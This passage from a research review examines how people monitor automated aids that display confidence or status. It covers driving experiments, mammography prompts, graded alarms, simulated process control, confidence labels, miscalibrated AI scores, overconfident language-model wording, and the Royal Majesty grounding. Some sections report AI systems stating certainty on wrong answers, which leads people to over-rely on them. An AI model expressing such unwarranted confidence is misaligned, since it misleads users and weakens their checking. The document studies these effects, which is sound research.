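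The planned path should reveal some failures that the boxes would not. The Iowa drift involved no object that the car could have failed to detect. If the car was following the wrong marking, the green line would have led onto the shoulder, and anyone looking at it could have seen the error.

All of these displays work only if the driver is looking, and a driver doing a quiz on her lap would miss both the gap and the line. Wang and colleagues describe no secondary task. They showed each driver a practice failure beforehand and stopped after every event to ask about awareness, trust and safety, which must have kept people alert. If complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, this experiment had little chance of producing it. The drivers also lacked the months of experience with correct boxes that might teach them to look only at boxed objects.

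### How close driving research has come to the right comparison

The relevant comparison is between people who face a failure while the indicator reads normal and people who face the same failure without an indicator. The table also includes Inagaki and colleagues' experiment, in which the braking alert failed to sound.

| Experiment | Comparison without the indicator | Indicator normal during the failure | Results for each condition |
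|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and colleagues | Icon and takeover requests, but no bar | Yes | No |
| Louw and colleagues | None | No, it showed the automation was off | Not applicable |
| Wang and colleagues | No overlay | No, its mistake was visible | Yes, after adjusting for awareness |
| Inagaki and colleagues | The same drivers, earlier in the session | Yes | Yes |

The oldest of the four experiments is therefore the closest to a proper test, but it used an alert. None of the four reports the comparison for a confidence bar.

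Other studies have used parts of the design. In *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) compared a continuous reliability display with a takeover request and with no display, a condition that Gaspar and colleagues lacked. Both displays improved takeovers. Her "unpredictable" failures had no outward cue on the road, but they were not silent, because drivers in the takeover-request condition still got their warning six seconds ahead. Some experiments on silent failure change the automation instead of the indicator. In one by Bianchi Piccinini and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, drivers braked later after a silent failure than people who had been driving manually.

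The Iowa and Leeds results also suggest that an experimenter would have to choose the difficulty carefully. Almost nobody in Iowa caught the silent failures, so a bar could hardly have lowered the detection rate there. Everybody in Leeds caught theirs, so only a strong effect would have lowered the rate. A useful test would be harder than the Leeds task and easier than the Iowa one. Drivers might read the Leeds road signs while doing the Iowa quiz, without being told that the car could fail unannounced, and half of them would have a bar that stayed green.

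## Monitoring and visual-search experiments: what people skip when nothing is flagged

Skipped checks are easier to count in some desk tasks than in driving, where it is hard to say how often the driver should look at the road. A radiologist can study any part of an X-ray for as long as she likes, and an operator in a simulated control room can open any gauge with a click. Experimenters can record these checks and sometimes compare them with a list of the checks the task required.

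### Cancers without a mark

Some software places prompts on areas of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might be cancer, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A film without prompts is a little like a full green confidence bar, since the software has found nothing to report.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what readers do when the software has missed a cancer. The study built on a British trial in which 50 readers each judged 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy women they correctly did not recall. But the software had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a harder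 set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. In those 30, the software had marked the cancer correctly in ten cases, marked only the wrong places in eleven, and marked nothing in nine.

Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with prompts and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. To find out whether the films were simply difficult, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge them without prompts, and this group recalled 68% of the cancers. The table shows how often each group recalled each kind of case. The last column compares the odds of recall (the number of recalls for each decision not to recall), calculated from the rounded percentages.

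| Kind of case | Recalled without prompts | Recalled with prompts | Odds with prompts ÷ odds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% | 0.47 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% | 0.58 |
| Cancer, unmarked | 46% | 21% | 0.31 |
| No cancer, marked | 13% | 8% | 0.58 |
| No cancer, unmarked | 12% | 6% | 0.47 |

The largest gap is for unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers later judged how hard each cancer was to find, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the 30 probably could not be detected on the films. Excluding those six cancers, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without prompts recalled 54%, a difference that is still statistically significant.

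However, the readers with prompts recalled fewer cases of every kind, with odds of recall roughly half those of the other group. They even recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped, although that difference could be chance. Without the six undetectable cancers, the odds ratio for unmarked cancers rises to 0.42, close to the 0.47 for correctly marked ones. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the readers with prompts were generally more reluctant to recall cases. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first.

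Unmarked cases still have lower ratios than wrongly marked ones, both with and without cancer, so the absence of marks may have had some effect of its own. The original trial, in which the same readers saw every case with and without prompts, gives some support for this. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman's films without prompts tended to move towards the correct decision not to recall her when they had prompts. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, though they accept that some of the changes could be random.

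*The message matters*, a paper on searching for rare cancers, describes a similar "over-reliance effect" in earlier experiments by Kunar, Drew and others. Readers miss fewer cancers when a prompt marks them correctly, but when the software marks nothing or marks the wrong place, they miss more than they would without it. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly certain, but the drop from 46% to 21% is a poor estimate of its size.

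### Were the readers complacent?

In the trial, a third of all cases had cancer, but the mix of cases implies that only about one in seven unmarked cases did. Readers could reasonably learn from this that an unmarked film was less worrying. In the new set, one in three unmarked cases had cancer, and the researchers hid the change so that readers would keep their usual habits.

Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. Five found the prompts more useful than before because they noticed fewer distracting ones. The software had indeed left 18 of the 30 healthy cases unmarked, compared with 6 to 11 in each set of the trial. But having fewer distractions had improved their opinion of software that was now missing two-thirds of the cancers, so by Moray's standard these readers were more misinformed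 than complacent.

Real screening gives readers even less chance to learn. Suppose 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer, and the software leaves 10% of the cancers and 30% of the healthy cases unmarked. About one in every 500 unmarked cases would then be a cancer. A reader who missed it might not find out until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

These readers seem to have taken a lack of marks as reassurance. An AI system that labels a whole examination "low-risk" would give that reassurance explicitly. The label might be right far more often than the older software was when it marked nothing. Readers would then have better reason to look quickly, but they would also see fewer of the mistakes that might lead them to look longer. To measure the label's effect, experimenters would have to show readers the same cancers that the AI had wrongly labeled low-risk, with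 and without the label.

### Unsearched, or seen and dismissed

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer in two ways. She may stop searching because nothing is flagged, before looking in the right place. Or she may notice a doubtful shadow but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues think both may have happened. Readers who dismissed unmarked shadows were using the software for something it was not designed to do, since it was meant only to help them find suspicious areas.

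Eye-tracking can help separate these explanations by measuring search coverage, the share of the image a reader has looked at. The experimenter draws a circle, roughly the size of the area people see sharply, around each point where the reader's eyes rested, then calculates how much of the image the circles cover. If a missed cancer lies outside every circle, the reader probably never examined it. If her eyes rested on it for a second or two, she either failed to recognise it or dismissed it.

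It isn't obvious how much coverage is enough. An expert may safely skip some areas, and she can take in more with her peripheral vision than a beginner can. A fall in coverage therefore shows that the prompts changed the search, but to show that the search became inadequate, the experimenter also has to know whether readers missed more of the unmarked cancers.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used eye-tracking to examine the drawbacks of prompts when cancers are rare. Rarity matters because in most experiments, including Alberdi and colleagues', cancer appears far more often than it would in a screening clinic. A reader who expects cancer in every second film has a strong reason to keep searching a film that has no prompts.

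The order of work also matters. The British trial told readers to examine the films normally before looking at the prompts, which should protect the first search. But a reader who knows that prompts are coming may search less thoroughly the first time. An eye-tracker could detect this by measuring how much of each film readers look at before the prompts appear.

### Alarms with more than two levels

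In control rooms, the usual indicator is an alarm that is either on or off, and false alarms are common. According to Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, some operators who lose trust in the alarms ignore them, which is dangerous, while others check every one against the raw information, which takes time from their other work.

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, is meant to solve this by showing how likely a problem is. In an early experiment, people did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. A coloured light or a synthetic voice told them how likely it was that the signal was present. The results indicated that such alarms can improve performance on both tasks without necessarily requiring more attention.

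An invented example shows how a graded alarm helps. Suppose 20 of 1,000 readings from a chemical plant indicate a real problem. A two-state alarm catches 18 of them and gives 80 false warnings. A graded alarm gives the same 98 warnings but marks each one red or amber.

| Signal | Times shown | Real problems | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state alarm on | 98 | 18 | 18% |
| Graded alarm, red | 24 | 14 | 58% |
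| Graded alarm, amber | 74 | 4 | 5% |
| No alarm, or green | 902 | 2 | 0.2% |

The operator has to treat all 98 warnings alike with the two-state alarm, but the graded one lets her act on red immediately and check amber when she has a moment. How much this helps depends on how long a check takes and how the warnings divide between the levels. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, reports two studies of these factors. The number of levels may matter too. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compares a two-state alarm with alarms of three and four levels.

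In the example, grading the warnings doesn't change the last row. The same two problems go unflagged, now under green instead of silence, so the operator has no better reason than before to skip the raw information. She could use the time she saves on red and amber to check more green readings or to do her other work. Designers can make green safer by setting amber to appear more readily, but then more of the amber warnings will be false.

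To measure complacency towards a reassuring signal, an experiment therefore needs to count how often people open the raw information when nothing is flagged, rather than how often they check an alert.

### Counting clicks in a simulated spacecraft

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology counted what engineering students skipped while supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system on a desktop computer. The system controlled oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions automatically, but parts of it sometimes failed. An automated aid sounded an alarm at each fault, named the likely cause and suggested repairs. The students also had to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

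The tank levels, flow rates and graphs were hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. The log of clicks therefore recorded what each student had asked to see. Bahner and colleagues derived two measures from it:

- For the alarm, they counted how many pieces of information a student opened per minute during the last two minutes before each fault, when the aid was reporting nothing wrong.
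- For the diagnosis, they listed the readings that someone would need in order to verify it, and calculated what share of these the student had opened before ordering the repair. A score of 1 meant a complete check.

Only the second measure has a level that counts as sufficient. Bahner and colleagues took this standard from Moray's idea of comparing people with a model of how they ought to sample information. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that in a later version of the same simulation, a student could verify most diagnoses with two to four readings. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment opened about 60% of what they needed, so by that standard they checked too little. There was no such standard for quiet periods, so we can say that one group checked more than another, but not that either checked enough.

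Clicks have the same weakness as eye movements, since a student can open a gauge without thinking about what it shows. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, and about a fifth of those had opened everything they needed to recognize the error.

### Practising with failures

Bahner and colleagues tested whether students would check the aid more if they had seen it fail during training. They told all 24 students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter made sure they noticed. It worked perfectly for the others. The researchers later excluded one student for not following instructions.

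In the later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent during the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before the readings went far out of range, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. These percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, a large difference even for such small groups. Bahner and colleagues do not explain why the first group had shrunk.

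The trained students also checked more while nothing was flagged, opening 19 pieces of information per minute compared with 14 for the others. But the students who caught the fault had not made significantly more checks beforehand than those who missed it, so the experiment does not show that the extra checks helped. The sample may have been too small to show a link, or the trained students may have known better which gauges to open and what a developing fault looked like.

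The protection did not extend to wrong advice. Students who had seen missed faults in training checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others, and accepted the wrong one about as often. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) that found the reverse. When the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, trainees later checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look around more while the aid was silent. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain, but the two experiments' results fit together well.

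Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) also found that exposure to failures reduced complacency, but they did not claim that it would remove the risk. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years later, however, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. Training on missed faults greatly reduced the number of students who missed the next one, but two of the eleven still did.

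This implies that practice with a confidence indicator should include failures that occur while the indicator reads normal, which the practice in Gaspar and colleagues' experiment did not.

### How long the effect lasts

The second silent failure in the Berlin test came only three faults after the first. This time, the students who had only been warned missed it 22% of the time, compared with 18% for the others. Experiencing one failure during the task had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. They could learn from it because a neglected fault pushed the readings so far out of range that they would eventually notice it.

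In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how the effect changes over a longer session. They divided 88 engineering students using a newer version of the simulation into four groups. For two groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start, then worked correctly through either 5 or 20 faults before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end. The other two groups had the same schedules without the early mistake.

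In the two longer sessions, which lasted about two hours, students who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. The gap did not shrink significantly as the aid continued to work. Trust, however, fell sharply after the early mistake and partly recovered over the next hour or so, so anyone relying on questionnaires alone would have thought the lesson was fading faster than it was. Inagaki and colleagues had also found that trust ratings recovered quickly after a missed alert, but their drivers may have remained careful.

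Across all four groups, two of the 44 students who had seen the early mistake (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The number of times the aid had been right beforehand, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. If complacency builds steadily as the aid keeps being right, the longer sessions should have produced more errors. Perhaps most of it builds within the first few successes, or two hours is too short to see the rest.

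Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, and four of these seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. Training that only raises the number of checks would not have helped them.

All of this evidence concerns wrong advice within one session. In the experiment on missed faults, students trained and were tested on the same day, and the trained group checked more throughout the first nine faults. Training about missed faults could therefore plausibly affect checking for an hour or two, but these results give no reason to expect that a demonstration at a car dealer's would still affect how someone drives months later.

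### From the desk to the road

The detection rates from these experiments should not be applied to cars, because the time available to catch a problem is so different. Someone checking a film for cancer can go back to a corner she skipped. The students monitoring the spacecraft had less time than that, but its faults developed gradually enough for an alert student to step in. The driver of a drifting car may have four seconds.

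Desktop tasks also lack some of the cues that drivers get. The students could not see a gauge until they clicked on it, whereas a driver may notice movement from the corner of her eye or feel the steering twitch, as the drivers in Leeds did. For this reason, the experiments may exaggerate how much people miss when they stop checking.

The frequency of failures probably has the opposite effect. The students in Bahner and colleagues' test met 14 faults in 100 minutes, and the aid mishandled three of them. Half the cases in Alberdi and colleagues' set had cancer. People who meet so many problems have good reason to stay alert and plenty of chances to learn. A driver whose car fails once a month has neither, and she is also unlikely to have had two days of practice or to read films professionally.

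The findings about what people infer when nothing is flagged seem more likely to carry over than the percentages. Film readers appear to treat a lack of marks as evidence that a film is normal, and the students did not generalise from bad advice to missing alarms. Neither result obviously depends on the pictures being still. Readers may also have seen a shadow and dismissed it because it was unmarked, which is especially relevant to a driver who feels a twitch and then sees a full green bar. Alberdi and colleagues could not confirm that this happened, but a simple simulator experiment could test it by adding a faint twitch to the steering while the bar stays green, then counting how many drivers look at the road afterwards and how many look only at the panel.

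## Decision aids that state a confidence, true or false

The students supervising the simulated spacecraft received diagnoses without being told how likely each one was to be right. Some decision aids state a confidence with each piece of advice, and the person then accepts or rejects the advice. The share of right advice people accept and the share of wrong advice they reject show how well they do this. Wrong advice given with high confidence corresponds to a silent failure.

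### Pilots flying into ice

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, meaning it loses lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and respond to ice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

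The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. This suggests they were still watching the aircraft, since pilots who had stopped would have been slow to notice a failing response. However, a drop in the displayed confidence may have prompted some of the reversals.

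A later paper on a different task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), gives more detail about the aid, whose advice was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and 25% of low-confidence trials. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. If there are two possible responses, that rule gives the right answer on 75% of low-confidence trials but rejects correct advice on the other 25%.

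About one in nine pieces of high-confidence advice was wrong, so the pilots encountered the counterpart of a silent failure. The main results combine these cases with all the others, so the display could still have made pilots more likely to follow high-confidence advice that was wrong, even though it clearly helped overall.

### Explanations and confidence labels

The 2024 paper reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles) for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, along with conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. They had 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned which was correct.

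In half of the missions, students saw only how much weight the aid gave each factor, and in the other half they also saw graphs of its calculations. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, much as the box was missing around an undetected pedestrian in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The study also compared two groups of students. For 67 of them, the aid labeled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the other 64 saw no label. The first group had learned that the labels meant 90% and 60%. Both figures were accurate, and the two labels were equally common.

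| Condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic explanation | 86% | 72% |
| Full explanation | 91% | 73% |
| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Somewhat confident" missions only | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" missions only | 91% | 64% |

The full explanation helped students accept correct advice and sped up their correct decisions by about a second. It did not help them reject wrong advice, even though the aid's mistakes were visible on the screen. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment on a similar task, people given a full explanation rejected wrong advice less often when the automation was more reliable. The benefit of explanations may also be small. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025)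 found no gain in accuracy in two further studies, but did find one when they pooled their work to date.

Confidence labels made no significant overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But when the aid's advice was labelled "highly confident", students accepted more of it, right or wrong, and made their correct decisions about 1.7 seconds sooner.

### When "highly confident" was wrong

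Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident". The researchers assigned the labels to wrong advice at random, so the mistakes labelled "highly confident" should have been no harder to spot than the others or than those shown to a group without labels. That group rejected 73% of wrong advice, which suggests that a "highly confident" label lowered the rejection rate by eight or nine points.

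This is close to the comparison the driving experiments lacked, but the paper does not test the difference between the groups. A rough calculation from its averages and spreads suggests the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17 points.

The drop barely affects the overall average because only a fifth of the wrong advice carried the "highly confident" label. Someone comparing only the overall scores would conclude the labels were harmless.

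The students' extra trust was not obviously a mistake. In every 100 missions, 45 of the "highly confident" recommendations were right and 5 were wrong. Compared with "somewhat confident" missions, students accepted right advice about 4 percentage points more often, which gained them 1.8 correct decisions, and rejected wrong advice about 10 points less often, which lost them 0.5. The extra trust was therefore worthwhile unless accepting bad advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. It could easily be that harmful in an aircraft, but in this experiment each mistake was just one wrong answer.

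### Advice for avoiding a collision at sea

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from stated confidence. In their second experiment, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from another vessel. An aid called Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of the 40 scenarios and was right in 24 of them. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

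| Stated confidence | Turns recommended | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% |
| 65–69% | 12 | 59% |

The percentages ranked the scenarios correctly but greatly understated the differences between them. A student who saw 67% on one trial and 77% on another had little reason to guess that the first recommendation had only about a 50% chance of being right and the second was certain to be right.

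Students who saw the confidence percentages followed right advice 76% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. They followed wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51%, but this difference was not significant, and the true difference could lie anywhere from about 7 points fewer to 26 points more. Every wrong recommendation came with a confidence below 75%, and there is no sign that these lower readings made students more careful. The experiment did not test how students respond to wrong advice given with high confidence.

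Across both groups, students followed 81% of the recommendations in the easiest scenarios and 64% in the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues think students learned from feedback that Caskade did badly on hard problems. If students could judge the difficulty from the ships' courses, the confidence percentages gave them little new information.

### Why the pilots gained more

The most likely explanation is that the pilots' display could change the best decision even for someone unable to check the advice. Suppose there are two options, and high and low confidence are equally common. In the icing task, a pilot who accepts all the advice is right 57% of the time, but one who rejects the low-confidence advice is right 82% of the time. In the vehicle task, a student who accepts all the advice is right 75% of the time, and rejecting the "somewhat confident" advice lowers this to 65%. The vehicle labels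 could therefore help only if they led students to check some recommendations more carefully.

The pilots also had to fly an aircraft. The 2024 paper points out that graded alarms helped in the experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues, where people had a second task. Someone with enough time to check every case gains little from knowing which to check first. If this is right, confidence information is most useful when people are busy, which is also when Parasuraman and Manzey would expect the most complacency.

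The format seems less important. The same paper cites experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether a picture had more blue or orange dots. An aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and no format improved how people used its advice. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw an AI's confidence became better at following its advice when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong.

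### False scores

All of the aids above were more often right when they stated higher confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately made the scores misleading. They asked 126 people, split into three groups, whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs, people said whether they thought the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and then judged 30 more. They got no feedback on either set.

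Few people noticed the false scores. 26% of those with the overconfident AI identified it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI identified it as underconfident. Guessing among the three answers would have been right about 33% of the time.

The participants could not have known that the scores were wrong, so they were not complacent in the strict sense. They saw only ten photographs and were not told the correct answers. Even someone who learned the correct answer every time would need about 140 photographs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 70%.

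The false scores still affected their decisions. People adopted the overconfident AI's advice more often than the calibrated AI's, and the underconfident AI's less often. Final answers were more accurate than first answers in every group, by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Overconfidence and underconfidence therefore did about equal harm here, but overconfidence would do more in a task where accepting a wrong answer could kill someone and rejecting a right one would only waste a minute.

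No group received the advice without a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether a false score is worse than none.

The way experimenters imitate overconfidence also matters. Li and colleagues raised the average confidence score by ten points. The simulated assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) becomes more overconfident as its stated confidence rises. By its formula, advice marked 65% is right about 60% of the time, and advice marked 95% about 80%. This pattern seems more dangerous, because the error is largest where people have the least reason to check.

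A false score can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's own confidence moved towards the AI's. This could help an overconfident person if the AI was less confident than she was, but it made her calibration worse if the AI was more confident. A person's own doubt is one of the few things that might prompt her to check a mistake the AI makes confidently, so losing it could matter a lot.

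### Does a warning help?

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people. Before the practice photographs, they told participants in a message whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each practice photograph, participants also learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice they learned how accurate the AI had been.

| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Identified the false confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
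|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | Not applicable | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | Not applicable | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. This is a modest result, because they had spent at least ten seconds on a page that gave them the answer and had ticked a box to say they understood it.

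People who received the warning about overconfidence accepted wrong advice less often than those without it, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the questionnaire, although the AI was as accurate as before.

People who were warned that the AI was underconfident had reason to follow its advice more, because it was right more often than its stated confidence implied. But their adoption of its advice hardly changed, and their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4. They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that something was wrong with the AI and trusted it less in general. Li and colleagues suggest that people may judge a machine socially, as they would a coworker who boasts or lacks confidence.

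The wording of the message may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That is twice the real gap, so people who took the example literally would have corrected too much. A message such as "when it says 80%, expect about 70%" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

General advice to be careful has not worked well either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people managing uninhabited vehicles received a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not make them more accurate.

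### Learning from repeated feedback

People can correct for false confidence when they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a question about moving dots, along with its confidence. There were equal numbers of dots in each of the two colours, so the picture didn't help. People had to judge from the confidence alone whether the AI was right, and they learned the outcome immediately.

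The AI was right half the time. In the overconfident version, the best rule was to believe it only when its confidence was above 75%. People using this version were right on 55% of the first ten trials and 87% of the last ten. Those with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

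log(v/(1 - v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 - c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to changes in its confidence. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the gap between v and what happened. With the average values for the overconfident AI, people took a stated 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right at the start, and about a 32% chance by the end.

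When the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other versions.

This result seems more hopeful than the photograph experiment, but the conditions were much easier. The confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have scored 97%, and participants got feedback on every trial. In the formula, b and w never change for a person who never learns the outcome, such as a driver who never notices her car's silent failures.

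### Certainty in words

Chatbots often express confidence in phrases such as "I think it's" or "it's definitely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three 2024 models to include such phrases when answering thousands of test questions in five languages. Among the answers worded as certain or nearly certain, 15% of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 39% of the larger Llama model's and 49% of the smaller one's. GPT-4o's error rate on these answers was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

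The researchers then asked bilingual people to answer hard geography questions with the help of an AI. Participants saw each question but only the opening words of the AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied heavily on confident wording in every language.

GPT-4o expressed doubt much more often in Japanese than in English, but the same people were also more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese. Perhaps they took it as ordinary politeness, since Japanese speakers hedge often. Designers therefore can't assume that "I think" warns people equally strongly in every language.

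Earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely even more on a plain answer, with no expression of confidence or doubt, than on one worded as certain. Models usually give plain answers unless a user asks them to express confidence or doubt. People may take the absence of a hedge as reassurance, as the film readers seemed to do with the absence of marks.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number instead of in words may not make it more accurate. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and 80% when it gave a numerical rating. Longer explanations can also mislead people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which they made 301 people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers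 from wrong ones.

### Agreeing with advice and failing to check it

Almost all of these experiments measured whether people agreed with the advice, which is an indirect measure of checking. A student who accepts wrong advice labeled as high-confidence may have ignored the raw information, or she may have studied it and decided the aid was more likely to be right. The faster decisions on "highly confident" missions fit the first explanation, but students might also have checked just as much and hesitated less.

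Each case in these tasks also appeared on the screen and required an answer, so nobody could miss one by looking elsewhere. A driver whose confidence bar is full and green has to decide for herself when to look up, for hours at a time. The students' sessions lasted two hours at most, and Li and Steyvers' sessions typically took nine minutes.

Rathi and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people check, because they let people either rely on the answer or look it up. Tatasciore and colleagues did too, by letting people choose whether to see the full explanation of each recommendation. People chose to see it on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. The risk attached to the decision made no difference, although by Moray's standard it should have. Adding confidence labels to Tatasciore's experiment would show whether people skip the explanation when the aid is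 "highly confident", and how many of its confident mistakes they miss as a result.

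## Accidents and road use: indicators people relied on outside the laboratory

Most of the laboratory sessions lasted two hours or less, so they provide little evidence about people who have relied on an indicator for months or years. Accident investigations provide some. In three well-documented accidents, a warning or status signal was wrong or missing, and trained crews continued as normal. None of the crews had a confidence bar, and the evidence that the signal reassured them is much stronger in one case than in the other two.

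### A ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, while carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost business came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces the error to a loose cable.

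About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable between its GPS receiver and antenna separated, and the receiver lost the satellite signal. It switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. These estimates did not correct for wind or current. Over the next day and a half, the wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour, while the map on the bridge showed it on its planned track.

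The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then displaying "SOL" and "DR", which meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. It had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had left unconnected. The receiver also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for this mark because they expected a receiver without satellites to send blanks or a frozen position. The map therefore switched from satellite positions to estimates without any visible change.

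The officers also had a position-fix alarm. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This check works well when the GPS position jumps about. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly however far the ship drifted. The engineering tests raised the problem of faults that disable a machine and its monitor together, but this alarm was in full working order.

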